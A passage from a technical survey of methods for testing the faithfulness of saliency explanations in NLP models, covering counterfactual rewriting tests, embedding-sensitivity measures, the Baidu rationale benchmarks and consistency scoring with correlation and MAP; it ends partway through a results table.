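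MiCE's edits are small but not necessarily the smallest possible, because part of an edit might have been enough to flip the prediction. Ross and colleagues also compared them with human edits on 76 reviews where the human edit had flipped the classifier's prediction. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only 30% of the original tokens that people had changed.

MiCE edits are a poor neutral standard for comparing saliency methods. MiCE uses gradients to choose where to edit, so any test of whether a method identifies the edited tokens would favor gradient methods.

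### From an edited pair to a test

A single flip is not very informative, since rewriting almost any part of a short review might change its label. The test therefore needs a control:

1. Run the saliency method on the original input and take its top k tokens as the rationale.
2. Rewrite only those tokens so that the text supports a different label.
3. In a second copy, rewrite k tokens from outside the rationale, with the same editor and the same target label.
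4. Run the classifier on both copies and record whether each prediction differs from the original one.
5. Repeat this over many inputs and compare the flip rates.

With $f(x_i)$ for the prediction on input $i$, $x_i^{r}$ for the copy with the named tokens rewritten and $x_i^{c}$ for the control copy, the comparison over $n$ inputs is

$$\text{flip gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[f(x_i^{r}) \neq f(x_i)] - \mathbf{1}[f(x_i^{c}) \neq f(x_i)]\right)$$

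where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If rewriting the named tokens flips 120 of 200 reviews and rewriting the control tokens flips 50, the gap is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. A gap near zero would mean that the method chose tokens no better than the control did.

For the running example, suppose a method names "superb". The predictions below are invented.

| Edit | Text | Prediction |
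|---|---|---|
| None | "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" | Positive |
| Named token | "the plot is thin but the acting is wooden" | Negative |
| Control token | "the plot is wooden but the acting is superb" | Positive |

Both copies use "wooden" to check whether the word is negative enough to flip this classifier from anywhere in the review. The control copy didn't flip, which supports the claim that "superb" mattered. However, the classifier may give more weight to a word after "but" than to one before it, and a single control can't rule out that explanation.

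### What a flip shows

If an edit flips the prediction, the prediction depends on what is in the edited positions, at least for the replacement the editor chose. But whether the prediction flips doesn't measure how much the model's confidence changed. With two labels, a drop in confidence in the original label from 0.92 to 0.55 leaves the prediction unchanged, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 flips it.

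If the prediction stays the same after the rewrite, the named tokens did not decide it on their own, but the model may still have used them. As with deletion, another word may carry the same evidence. The replacement may also have been too mild, since "decent" might leave the review positive where "wooden" would not. A low flip rate is therefore strong evidence against a method only if the same editor flips the prediction more often when it rewrites the same number of other tokens.

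Human edits also usually change several things at once, so a flipped prediction shows only that something in the edited text mattered. In one of Kaushik and colleagues' pairs, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Ross and colleagues found that their film-review classifier relied heavily on such ratings. In one mostly favourable review, changing "7/10" to "4/10" was enough to make the prediction negative. If a classifier like that flips after the worker's edit, the rating may be the whole reason, and the test would then wrongly credit a method that named only "worst".

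Undoing parts of the edit can show which changes flipped the prediction. Suppose a person rewrites the running example as "the plot is thin and the acting is wooden", and the prediction flips. If it also flips when only "superb" changes, then changing "but" was unnecessary. If neither change flips it alone, both were needed. The number of possible combinations doubles with each separate change, so five changes give 32.

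### Counting how many tokens must change

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh turned rewriting into a score for saliency methods. They mask the top 10% of a text's tokens and have an editor model fill the gaps to suit the label that the classifier ranked second. If the prediction doesn't flip, they mask another 10%, and they stop at 50%. The fewer tokens the editor needs, the better the ranking. These are the average percentages for 200 short film-review snippets with one of their three editors:

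| Method | Fine-tuned Gemma | Off-the-shelf Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Leave-one-out, zeroing the token | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Random ranking | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |

Gradient size and leave-one-out clearly beat random ranking on the fine-tuned model. Their advantage is much smaller on the off-the-shelf model, where no method consistently beat random ranking on a news-topic dataset. Texts that never flip count as 50%, which pulls all the averages together and understates the differences between methods. Integrated gradients may also have scored worse because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated it roughly, using only five steps between the baseline and the input.

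### The smallest change to an embedding

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, avoid having to choose replacement words. Their sensitivity measure shifts the embeddings of the rationale tokens, leaves all the others alone and looks for the smallest shift that flips the prediction. (Their stability measure is a consistency test.) For a rationale $r$, the measure is

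$$\epsilon_r = \min \|\delta_r\|_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(e(x)+\delta_r) \neq y$$

where $e(x)$ holds the embeddings of the input, $y$ is the original prediction and $\delta_r$ is zero for every token outside the rationale. The size $\|\delta_r\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A smaller $\epsilon_r$ is better, because it means that the model is more sensitive to the named tokens. Nobody can compute the minimum exactly for a large network, so Yin and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps against the model's confidence while staying within a set distance. A binary search then finds the smallest distance that works. They do this for the top 10% to 50% of tokens and combine the results into one score.

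They tested 200 examples from each of three datasets. The results for BERT on short film-review snippets include:

| Method | Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 |
| VaPGD (new method) | 0.373 | 0.542 |
| Gradient size | 0.371 | 0.546 |
| Random | 0.202 | 0.853 |

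LIME has the best comprehensiveness score but ranks fourth of eight methods on sensitivity. The two measures' rankings differ more for a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, on Yelp reviews. Integrated gradients have the best comprehensiveness score there, 0.780, but their sensitivity is 12.394, not far from the 14.242 for random rankings. VaPGD has the best sensitivity, 8.943, but a comprehensiveness score of only 0.166.

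Some of this follows from the mathematics of the measure. Let $m$ be the predicted class's lead over the other class, and $g_i$ the gradient of that lead for token $i$. If the model is roughly linear over small shifts, the cheapest way to remove the lead is to move each embedding directly against its gradient. The shift needed is then

$$\epsilon_r \approx \frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in r}\|g_i\|^2}}$$

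Suppose the lead is 0.8 and the gradients for "superb" and "thin" have sizes 2.0 and 1.5. Then $\epsilon_r$ is 0.40 for "superb" alone and 0.32 for both words. The best k tokens are always those with the largest gradients, so ranking tokens by gradient size is close to optimal by design. VaPGD has a similar advantage because it also scores tokens with projected gradient descent.

The same example shows how sensitivity differs from deletion. Adding "thin" to the rationale made both removal scores worse, but it cannot worsen the true minimum, since changing only "superb" is still allowed. Yin and colleagues want this behaviour. For example, a positive prediction might survive the deletion of a negative verb such as "hate" but flip if the verb became more negative.

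Small embedding shifts also change the rest of the model's output less than deletion does. For a grammatical parser, the trees before and after the edit had a similarity of about 0.95 under the sensitivity measure and about 0.8 under deletion. But a shifted embedding generally doesn't correspond to an actual word, so this test lacks the fluent text that made rewriting attractive.

### Inserting a reason and looking for it in the explanation

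In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) test explanations that a model writes in ordinary sentences. They insert a few words into the input and keep the cases where the prediction changes. Since the inserted words changed the prediction, the new explanation should mention at least one of them. In one example, inserting "blue" before "suit" in "a tall person in a suit" changed the model's answer from neutral to contradiction, but its explanation, "a man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

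An editor model tried four candidate insertions at each of four random positions, and a baseline inserted random adjectives and adverbs. On e-SNLI, the editor changed the prediction for 50% to 60% of examples, depending on how the researchers trained the explaining model. The explanation left out the inserted words in 41% to 53% of those cases. Counting either kind of insertion, the test found unfaithful explanations for 31% to 37% of all e-SNLI examples and 49% to 59% of examples in a set of common-sense questions. The automatic check looks for the inserted words themselves, so it would count a paraphrase as an omission, but a manual check of 800 examples found no such paraphrases.

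Atanasova and colleagues point out that an insertion might make the model rely on another part of the input, so an explanation mentioning only that part could be accurate. They expect this to be rare but did not test it.

This differs from testing token scores in two ways. The explanation comes after the edit, whereas a rewriting test uses the explanation of the original input to choose what to edit. Also, an explanation written as a sentence either mentions "blue" or doesn't, while a saliency method scores every token, so one would have to decide how high "blue" must rank to count as a mention. Leave-one-out would also have an unfair advantage, because if one inserted word flips the prediction, deleting it restores the original input and prediction, which automatically gives the word a high score.

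Insertions can reveal cues that saliency scores for the original input cannot, because a saliency method scores only text that is already there. Ross and colleagues trained a question-answering model on data in which the phrase "It is interesting to note that" often came just before the sentence with the answer. The phrase appeared in 17.2% of the edits that MiCE found for this model.

### Edits written by large language models

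A large language model can now write the edits without special training. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had each of ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models label a text, rewrite it with as few changes as possible to get the other label, and then label the result. On film reviews, the flip rate was 3% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 82% for one with 70 billion. For Qwen, it rose from 17% at 1.5 billion parameters to 94% at 72 billion. The share of changes that fell inside ERASER's human rationales also rose, from 29% for the smallest Qwen model to 54% for the largest.

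Kalyvas and colleagues call the flip rate faithfulness, but a model could flip its prediction by rewriting words it had never relied on. Their rationale-guided prompt is closer to a test of an explanation, because the model first lists the words that caused its label and then edits only some of those words. Of the three prompts, it produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 settings, and the most overlap with human rationales also in 15 of 20. Compared with the plain prompt, the flip rate rose in 11 settings and fell in 9, which is mixed evidence for their conclusion that the rationale-guided prompt lowers it. The rate fell on both datasets for every Qwen model with 14 billion parameters or more. For those models at least, edits that overlapped more with human rationales changed the prediction less often.

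Language models also have difficulty making edits that are both small and effective. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that frontier models almost always flipped their own predictions when they could edit freely, but they made far larger changes than necessary. When instructed to make the smallest possible edit, they usually changed too little to flip the prediction. A failed flip may therefore result from the editor, which is another reason to use the same editor for the control.

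Saliency scores can help an editor decide where to make changes. *FitCF* (2025) found that a language model made better edits when saliency scores for BERT picked the important words than when it picked them itself. But in *iFlip* (2026), where a language model revises its edit over several rounds, feedback based on saliency scores flipped fewer SNLI predictions than other kinds of feedback. The scores were also less faithful on SNLI than on the other two datasets, so they may have pointed the editor to the wrong words. Another possible reason is that changing a few words may not be enough to alter how two sentences relate. *iFlip* also reports that older methods often change only part of a name, which leaves the prediction the same, or insert words that don't fit the context.

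Researchers must also choose which model to use to check whether the label has flipped. According to *Truth or Twist?* (2025), they used to use mostly classifiers such as BERT, and now often use the same language model that wrote the edit. Either may be reasonable for checking whether the text's meaning has changed. But to test a saliency explanation, the prediction has to come from the model being explained, because another model's prediction may flip for a different reason.

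## How annotators build rationales and paired inputs that keep the reason the same

A consistency test, such as changing "plot" to "story" in the running example, leaves no gaps in the text, so the model's input isn't a fragment. *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) points out another problem with deletion. A review with all its evidence removed is neither positive nor negative, but a sentiment classifier still has to output one of the two.

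Consistency tests also work on tasks without class probabilities, because they need only the token scores for the original and edited inputs. In reading comprehension, for example, a model answers a question by copying words from a passage, so it has no fixed set of labels whose probabilities a removal test could track.

The hard part is writing the edits. Someone has to preserve the model's reason without knowing what that reason is.

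### Swapping nouns in template sentences

Ding and Koehn chose a task in which grammar should largely determine the reason for the correct prediction. Their language models read the beginning of a sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, or whether the next pronoun is masculine or feminine. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the verb should be singular because "consultant" is singular. Ding and Koehn call "consultant" the cue, and they call "parents" the attractor because it points to the wrong answer.

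Several factors normally affect a language model's next-word prediction at once. After "At the polling station people", it might score "vote" above "votes" because "people" is plural, and above "sing" because of "polling station". To isolate the first factor, Ding and Koehn replaced each model's final layer with one trained to output only the grammatical tag, such as "plural".

They also collected natural text from news articles and other documents, but used it only for their other tests. They considered it "quite tricky" to edit such text without changing the explanation. One reason may be that natural text often contains several cues and attractors, while each of their template sentences has exactly one of each.

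Ding and Koehn took their template sentences from two existing test sets, Syneval for number and Winobias for gender. Many Syneval sentences differ only in the words after the point where the model makes its prediction. Ding and Koehn removed these duplicates and kept only the sections with distracting nouns, which reduced 249,760 sentences to 6,280 sentence beginnings. They also took 1,000 sentences from Winobias that each mention one male and one female person.

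They found 24 templates for number and 254 for gender in which nouns could change while their number or gender stayed the same. They then paired the first example from each template with the others from that template. One gender template produces both "The grandmother examined the grandson for injuries because" and "The aunt examined the groom for injuries because". Every word has a counterpart in the same position, so the two sets of scores are easy to compare.

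This is about as controlled as an edit to text can be, but the reason might still change. "Nun" and "woman" are both feminine, but a model with few examples of "nun" in its training data may rely more on the rest of the sentence. Most people would also find either pronoun equally natural after the gender sentences, so the model's choice may depend on something other than the noun that Ding and Koehn treat as the cue.

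Templates also cover very little of what people use language models for. Ding and Koehn acknowledge that each kind of agreement needs its own test set, and suggest that researchers could generate the edits automatically in future work.

### Editing ordinary text by hand

A team at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had people write the edits instead. The team's first dataset of this kind, presented in *DuTrust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), was in Chinese and covered only sentiment. The team collected 1,502 texts from users of Baidu's sentiment-analysis service and had annotators write one edited copy of each.

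They also tested whether automatic edits could replace handwritten ones by training a sentiment model on additional examples from TextFlint, a tool that edits text by fixed patterns. The model's accuracy on TextFlint's edits rose from 85.9% to 91.3%, but its accuracy on the handwritten edits fell from 76.8% to 74.0%. This is a reason to doubt that automatic edits can replace handwritten ones, although the result comes from one model and concerns accuracy rather than explanations.

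Many of the edits in *DuTrust*, however, are unsuitable for a consistency test. In 774 of the 1,502 pairs, the annotator replaced an explicit opinion with an implicit one. For example, a complaint about the staff of a photo shop became "I will never visit this photo shop again!" Another kind of edit made a review negative by changing a shop full of plants and flowers to one full of flies and mosquitoes. A model that handles these edits correctly has to rely on different words than it did for the original, so a changed explanation would not be a fault.

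Most edits in the 2022 benchmark by Wang and colleagues are much smaller. The benchmark covers three tasks in English and Chinese, with about 2,000 pairs for each.

| Task | English source | English pairs | Chinese source | Chinese pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text positive or negative? | Film reviews | 1,999 | Users of Baidu's sentiment service | 2,160 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | Quora questions | 2,248 | LCQMC | 2,146 |
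| What is the answer in this passage? | SQuAD 2.0 | 1,969 | DuReader | 2,315 |

Annotators could choose from three types of edit. The last column below applies each type to the running example.

| Edit | Example from the benchmark | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert, delete or replace dispensable words | "what are some reasons to travel alone" becomes "list some reasons to travel alone" | "overall, the plot is thin but the acting is superb" |
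| Replace important words with synonyms or related words | "i hate you" becomes "i dislike you" | "the plot is thin but the acting is excellent" |
| Change the syntax but not the meaning | "the customer commented the hotel" becomes "the hotel is commented by the customer" | "though the plot is thin, the acting is superb" |

The syntax edit of the running example removes "but". If the classifier relied on that word and a faithful method scored it highly, the explanation would have to change even though the meaning stayed the same.

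For each task, two annotators wrote the edits and recorded the correct answer for each edited text. They wrote at least one edit per original and at least 100 of each type. Two other annotators then reviewed the edits and answers, correcting them where needed. Wang and colleagues put the accuracy of the reviewed examples above 95% and attribute this to the task being fairly easy.

That figure means that people found the examples correct. It isn't evidence that 95% of the edits preserved a model's reason, because the annotators couldn't observe that. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on human intuition to predict how each edit should affect the model.

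*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a study in which five graduate students each judged 20 edits, such as changing "role" to "character" in a complaint about "weird resonances between actor and role". The students saw the model's original prediction and its rationale, and said whether the prediction should change. If they thought it should, they also marked a new rationale. These judgments can catch an edit that accidentally changes the meaning, but a classifier may still treat "role" and "character" differently when no person would.

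### What annotators mark as the evidence

A consistency test compares two model rationales, so it doesn't strictly need a human rationale. The Baidu benchmark includes human rationales mainly to measure plausibility on the same inputs. The average length of the human rationales also sets how many top-scoring tokens count as the model rationale, as in ERASER.

Wang and colleagues require a human rationale to meet three criteria:

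- *Sufficient:* a person could give the correct answer from the marked tokens alone.
- *Compact:* every marked token is necessary, so without any one of them the answer would change or become difficult to give.
- *Comprehensive:* the unmarked text does not imply the answer, because the annotator has marked all the evidence.

These criteria come partly from research on models that select their own rationales. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu, Chang and colleagues study systems in which one network selects words from a text and a second network predicts the label from those words. Training can lead the first network to always select the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one, so that the second network can predict the label from the word's position. That selection is sufficient and as short as possible, but it doesn't explain why the text has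 that label.

A comprehensiveness condition rules this out, because the code leaves all the real evidence in the unselected text. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ its label, $R$ the selected words and $R^c$ the rest. Yu and colleagues require

$$p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(Y \mid R^c) \geq H(Y \mid R) + h$$

where $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the label, and $h$ is a fixed margin. The first condition is sufficiency. The second is comprehensiveness, which means that someone who sees only the unselected words must be more uncertain about the label, by at least $h$, than someone who sees only the selected ones. Their compactness condition differs from Baidu's, since it asks for few words in few unbroken stretches and not for every word to be necessary.

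Annotators may mark one good reason for a label and stop, so a saliency method that highlights another good reason would seem implausible. To avoid this, DeYoung and colleagues collected comprehensive rationales, which mark all the supporting evidence, for the test examples of some ERASER datasets.

Comprehensiveness and compactness conflict when a text contains two independent reasons. One Chinese review in Baidu's DuExplain sentiment dataset, on the code-sharing site OpenI, calls a photo shop rubbish and says the staff have a bad attitude. Either complaint is enough to make the review negative, so a rationale that includes both isn't compact, but one that leaves either out isn't comprehensive.

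Annotators mark all the evidence and then divide it into sets, each of which is sufficient and compact on its own. In the photo shop example, the sets are "rubbish shop" and "attitude bad". When measuring plausibility, Wang and colleagues compare the model's rationale with the set it matches best, so finding only one of the complaints doesn't lower a method's score.

In the 2022 benchmark, the English sentiment texts have 2.1 sets of evidence on average and the Chinese ones have 1.4. The other two tasks average 1.0, so dividing the evidence into sets makes almost no difference there.

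The share of text that annotators marked also depends heavily on the task. They marked about 10% of the input in reading comprehension and 20% in English sentiment, but 50% in English similarity and 67% in Chinese similarity. If a method picked tokens at random in Chinese similarity, about two-thirds of them would therefore be tokens that annotators had marked.

According to Wang and colleagues, none of the 12 earlier datasets they list meets all three criteria. Such judgements are debatable. For example, Wang and colleagues classify the rationales in e-SNLI as not comprehensive, but Carton and colleagues expected them to be comprehensive because the texts are short and annotators were instructed to mark every relevant word.

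### Scoring and correcting the rationales

For each task, two college students majoring in languages saw the correct answer and marked the tokens that supported it. Three senior annotators, full-time employees with a lot of experience in this work, then scored these rationales. The last column below is calculated from the thresholds, assuming all three scored every rationale.

| Criterion | Scale | Required average | Lowest scores that pass |
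|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 1 (cannot support the answer) to 3 (can support it) | 3.0 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Compact | 1 (has redundant tokens) to 4 (concise) | 3.6 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Comprehensive | 1 (not comprehensive) to 3 (comprehensive) | 2.6 | 3, 3, 2 |

All three scorers thus had to be confident that a rationale was sufficient, but one could be unsure about each of the other criteria. A rationale that missed any threshold went back to the students for correction, and the senior annotators scored it again. If it still failed after three rounds, the team discarded it. The work took about a month and a half per task and cost about 15.5 yuan per example.

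The procedure is careful but has two weaknesses. The senior annotators scored rationales that someone else had already marked, and people may approve a reasonable choice they would not have made themselves. High scores are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than if several people had marked the same words independently. Discarding the failures probably also favours texts whose evidence is easy to identify, and saliency methods may do better on those than on ordinary text.

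### Predicting from the rationale alone

Wang and colleagues also checked the human rationales by giving models only the marked tokens. These are the results for RoBERTa-base, with accuracy for the first two tasks and F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, for reading comprehension:

| Data | Full text | Rationale only | Text without the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sentiment | 93.8 | 92.4 | 70.6 |
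| English similarity | 92.7 | 89.3 | 54.8 |
| English reading | 71.7 | 80.8 | – |
| Chinese sentiment | 59.8 | 77.0 | 50.2 |
| Chinese similarity | 85.5 | 88.1 | 48.8 |
| Chinese reading | 65.8 | 89.3 | – |

The model loses only 1.4 points on English sentiment when it is given a fifth of the text. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rationales are sufficient, and the evidence for that dataset is fairly strong.

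However, the model does better on the rationale than on the full text in four of the six rows, which suggests that the check is too easy. Some of the model's success on rationales comes from the annotators doing part of the task for it, since they knew the correct answer and marked only what supported it. In the running example, they would mark "superb" and leave out "thin", so the model would not have to weigh one against the other. In reading comprehension, they cut the input to about a tenth of its length and kept the part with the answer.

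The last column is a problem for comprehensiveness. Without any of the marked words, RoBERTa-base still classifies 70.6% of the English sentiment texts correctly and the larger RoBERTa 74.4%, while guessing between two labels would get about half right. Either the annotators missed some of the evidence, or the models use cues that people would not mark, such as "spielberg" in the film reviews discussed earlier.

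Wang and colleagues list the quality of human rationales as an open problem because this check, like removal tests, is weakened by using cut-up text that is unlike the original inputs. Even a perfect result would not show whether the model relied on the marked words when given the full text.

The Chinese sentiment row has a different problem, since 59.8% is poor accuracy for a choice between two labels, although the same model reached 95.1% on test data from the source it was trained on. The consistency test can still run on this model because the test doesn't require correct predictions.

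### Rationales for a masked word

Models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, built a dataset to test explanations of this kind of prediction. It covers five abilities:

| Ability | Example, shortened | Hidden word | English pairs | Chinese pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Aeroflot's fleet of 285 ___ is being repainted | planes | 1,365 | 701 |
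| Semantics | Austin has a total ___ of 703.95 square kilometres | area | 793 | 1,210 |
| Knowledge | The country ___ is directly to the east of Belgium | Germany | 295 | 300 |
| Reasoning | Broken glass stabbed the man's eyes, then he went ___ | blind | 300 | 300 |
| Computation | A 4-foot tree grows 5 feet a year and takes ___ years to reach 29 feet | 5 | 307 | 400 |

The knowledge and computation examples started as questions. The team replaced the question phrase with its answer and then hid the answer. For the reasoning examples, they took a statement and its cause or effect from an existing dataset and joined them with a word such as "because" or "so".

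Several words can often fill a gap in a sentence equally well, so three annotators judged how predictable each hidden word was. The team kept an example only if all three thought the word was the only answer or among the three most likely. This filter also helps a consistency test, because when many words fit equally well, a harmless edit can easily change the model's prediction.

The annotation procedure is otherwise much the same as in the other Baidu benchmark, with the same thresholds for sufficiency and compactness and three rounds of correction. But Shen and colleagues dropped comprehensiveness, which they consider unsuitable for language models' predictions. They don't say why, but a likely reason is that almost any part of the context can help with choosing a word. In the Aeroflot sentence, "285" indicates a plural, "Aeroflot" and "fleet" suggest aircraft, and "repainted" rules out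 passengers. An annotator who had to mark all the evidence might mark nearly the whole sentence.

The human rationales in this dataset support the correct word, which the models often failed to predict. In English, the larger RoBERTa's top guess was right for 5.1% of the knowledge examples and 2.0% of the computation examples. The rationales do little to explain the wrong predictions.

Shen and colleagues report accuracy separately for each type of edit, which gives some indication of whether the edits were as harmless as the annotators believed. For RoBERTa-base in Chinese, changing dispensable or important words changed accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the five abilities. Changing the syntax lowered it from 47.0% to 31.7% on semantics and from 26.1% to 15.9% on reasoning. The model must have changed its answer for many of those pairs, so we should not expect its explanation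 to stay the same. The small differences for the other edits are only weak evidence that those edits were harmless, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in an average.

### Whether changing an important word should change the answer

The two 2022 benchmarks contradict each other about edits to important words, even though several people worked on both. Wang and colleagues write that these edits should change both the prediction and the rationale, while Shen and colleagues write that they change only the rationale. Their example replaces "stabbed" with "pierced", and the man still goes blind.

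The examples in the first benchmark fit the second description better. "I dislike you" is milder than "i hate you" but still negative. In another pair, a film's "fresh dialogue" and "energetic music" become "novel dialogue" and "vigorous music", and the label stays positive. Wang and colleagues also write in the same paper that such edits only "may" change the prediction and that most edited examples keep the original answer.

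The contradiction may have started in *DuTrust*. It also gives replacing "hate" with "dislike" as an example, but for a type of edit that is supposed to change the label. The later benchmark seems to have kept the example and part of the description but changed the type of edit.

A consistency test rewards stable explanations, so it should exclude pairs in which the edit is supposed to change the prediction, since a faithful explanation may need to change too. If the prediction is supposed to stay the same, the rationale changes only in that "dislike" replaces "hate". The test then has to treat the two words as a match, or it will penalise a method for correctly identifying the important word in both inputs.

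Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using only the pairs for which the model's prediction is the same on both texts. They have to select these pairs separately for each model, because "dislike" might be mild enough to change one classifier's label but not another's.

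## Scoring whether the explanation stayed the same, and what the scores showed

Once researchers have a pair of inputs, they run the same saliency method on both and score how similar the two explanations are. Ding and Koehn correlate the token scores, while the Baidu team mainly compares how the tokens rank by score. The same two explanations can score as almost identical on one measure and quite different on the other.

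### Correlating the token scores

Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. For each aligned token $t$, let $a_t$ be its score in the original input and $b_t$ its score in the perturbed one. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2 \cdot \sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. A value of 1 means the two lists have the same pattern, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means opposite patterns. Only the pattern counts, so doubling every score in one list changes nothing.

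Ding and Koehn's template sentences have a counterpart for every word, but most handwritten edits don't. Shen and colleagues pair each inserted or deleted word with an imaginary token whose score is 0. They don't say how they treat a replaced word, which could pair with its replacement or count as one deletion and one insertion. These two treatments give very different results. The table uses the invented scores for the running example ("superb" 0.6, "but" 0.2, "acting" 0.1, "thin" −0.4, the rest 0) and assumes the edit leaves all other scores unchanged.

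| Edit | Pairing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "overall", which gets a score of 0 | "overall" with an imaginary token | 1.00 |
| Insert "overall", which gets a score of 0.3 | "overall" with an imaginary token | 0.93 |
| "superb" becomes "excellent", also 0.6 | the two words with each other | 1.00 |
| "superb" becomes "excellent", also 0.6 | each word with an imaginary token | 0.34 |

Shen and colleagues leave out syntactic edits because those are difficult to align. They also count only the pairs whose correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.05). For an input of ten tokens, a correlation must be at least about 0.63 in absolute value to be significant, so the average omits many of the pairs on which the explanation changed most. This probably makes their reported correlations, which go up to 0.99, too high.

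### Comparing the rankings

The other measure is MAP, short for mean average precision, although search-engine researchers use that name for a somewhat different quantity. It ranks the tokens of each input by score and asks how much the two rankings overlap at the top. Let $X^o$ and $X^p$ be the ranked lists for the original and the perturbed input. Then

$$\text{MAP} = \frac{1}{|X^p|}\sum_{i=1}^{|X^p|}\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} G(x_j^p, X^o_{1:i})$$

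where $X^o_{1:i}$ holds the top $i$ tokens of the original, and $G$ is 1 if the token $x_j^p$ is among them and 0 if not. In words, take the top token of each list, then the top two, and so on. Each time, work out the share of tokens in common, and then average the shares.

Suppose there are four tokens and the edit swaps the top two:

| Tokens compared | Original | Perturbed | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
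| Top 1 | superb | but | 0 |
| Top 2 | superb, but | but, superb | 1 |
| Top 3 | superb, but, acting | but, superb, acting | 1 |
| Top 4 | superb, but, acting, plot | but, superb, acting, plot | 1 |

The MAP is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If the bottom two tokens had swapped instead, it would be (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 1)/4, or about 0.92, so changes near the top lower the score more.

MAP doesn't need an alignment, so it also works when an edit changes the word order. But it doesn't account for how far apart the scores are. Suppose four tokens score 0.60, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and after the edit the second and fourth swap scores. Nothing important has changed, and the correlation is above 0.99, but MAP falls to 0.79.

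A replaced word is a bigger problem. If "superb" becomes "excellent" and stays at the top, the two lists are "superb, but, acting, plot" and "excellent, but, acting, plot". "Excellent" is not in the original list, so the shares are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the MAP is 0.48. The explanation gives the same role to the same part of the sentence but loses about half its score. Replacing "plot" at the bottom of the list would lower the MAP by only 0.06. MAP therefore penalises a method most when the annotator has replaced the word that the method correctly ranks first.

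### What chance alone would give

Two unrelated rankings also overlap. If both are random orderings of the same $n$ tokens, any given token has a probability of $i/n$ of being in the original's top $i$, so the expected share in common at step $i$ is $i/n$. Averaging over all $n$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{i}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2n}$$

which is about one half. If the lists contain only the top $k$ tokens, the average stops at $k$:

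$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{i}{n} = \frac{k+1}{2n}$$

For a 20-token sentence, the MAP expected by chance is 0.525 with full lists and 0.125 with the top four tokens. A MAP of 0.40 would therefore be worse than chance with full lists but far better than chance with the top four tokens.

The Baidu papers are unclear about which list they used. In *DuTrust*, Wang and colleagues refer to a "sorted token importance list", which sounds like it includes every token. In the 2022 benchmark, Wang and colleagues refer to a "sorted rationale token list", and elsewhere in that paper, including the appendix, a rationale means the top k tokens. Shen and colleagues refer only to token lists.

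The results suggest that MAP was computed on top-k lists, at least in 2022. With full lists, the lowest possible MAP for two rankings of the same tokens in a long text is about 0.31 (1 − ln 2). A completely reversed ranking gets this score, because the two lists must share more and more tokens after the halfway point. Yet one model in the 2022 benchmark got 0.18 on reading comprehension, where the passages are long and an edit may change only a few words of the question. Shen and colleagues also found that MAP rises as the rationale gets longer, which couldn't happen if they used every token regardless of the rationale's length.

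If that reading is right, the score expected by chance is roughly half the share of the text that the rationale covers, or about 0.10 for English sentiment, 0.25 for English similarity and 0.05 for English reading comprehension, and slightly more for short texts. Part of the rise with rationale length would then be automatic, since two random rankings would show a rise too, but Shen and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the highest-ranked words make poor explanations.

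### Results on template sentences

Ding and Koehn tested three kinds of language model, all trained on Wikipedia articles. The LSTM and the QRNN are older designs that pass information from word to word. The Transformer uses attention, as today's large language models do. Besides the plain gradient and integrated gradients, they tested SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the embeddings 30 times and averages the resulting gradients.

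In the table, plausibility is the share of cases where the noun that matches the model's answer scores higher than the other noun, so random scores would give 0.5. Consistency is the average Pearson correlation within a pair when the answer being explained is the correct number or, for gender, the feminine pronoun.

| Model | Method | Number: plausibility | Number: consistency | Gender: plausibility | Gender: consistency |
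|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient | 0.304 | 0.532 | 0.403 | 0.447 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.950 | 0.481 | 0.984 | 0.560 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.888 | 0.736 | 0.881 | 0.735 |
| QRNN | Gradient | 0.511 | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.566 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.707 | 0.166 | 0.790 | 0.184 |
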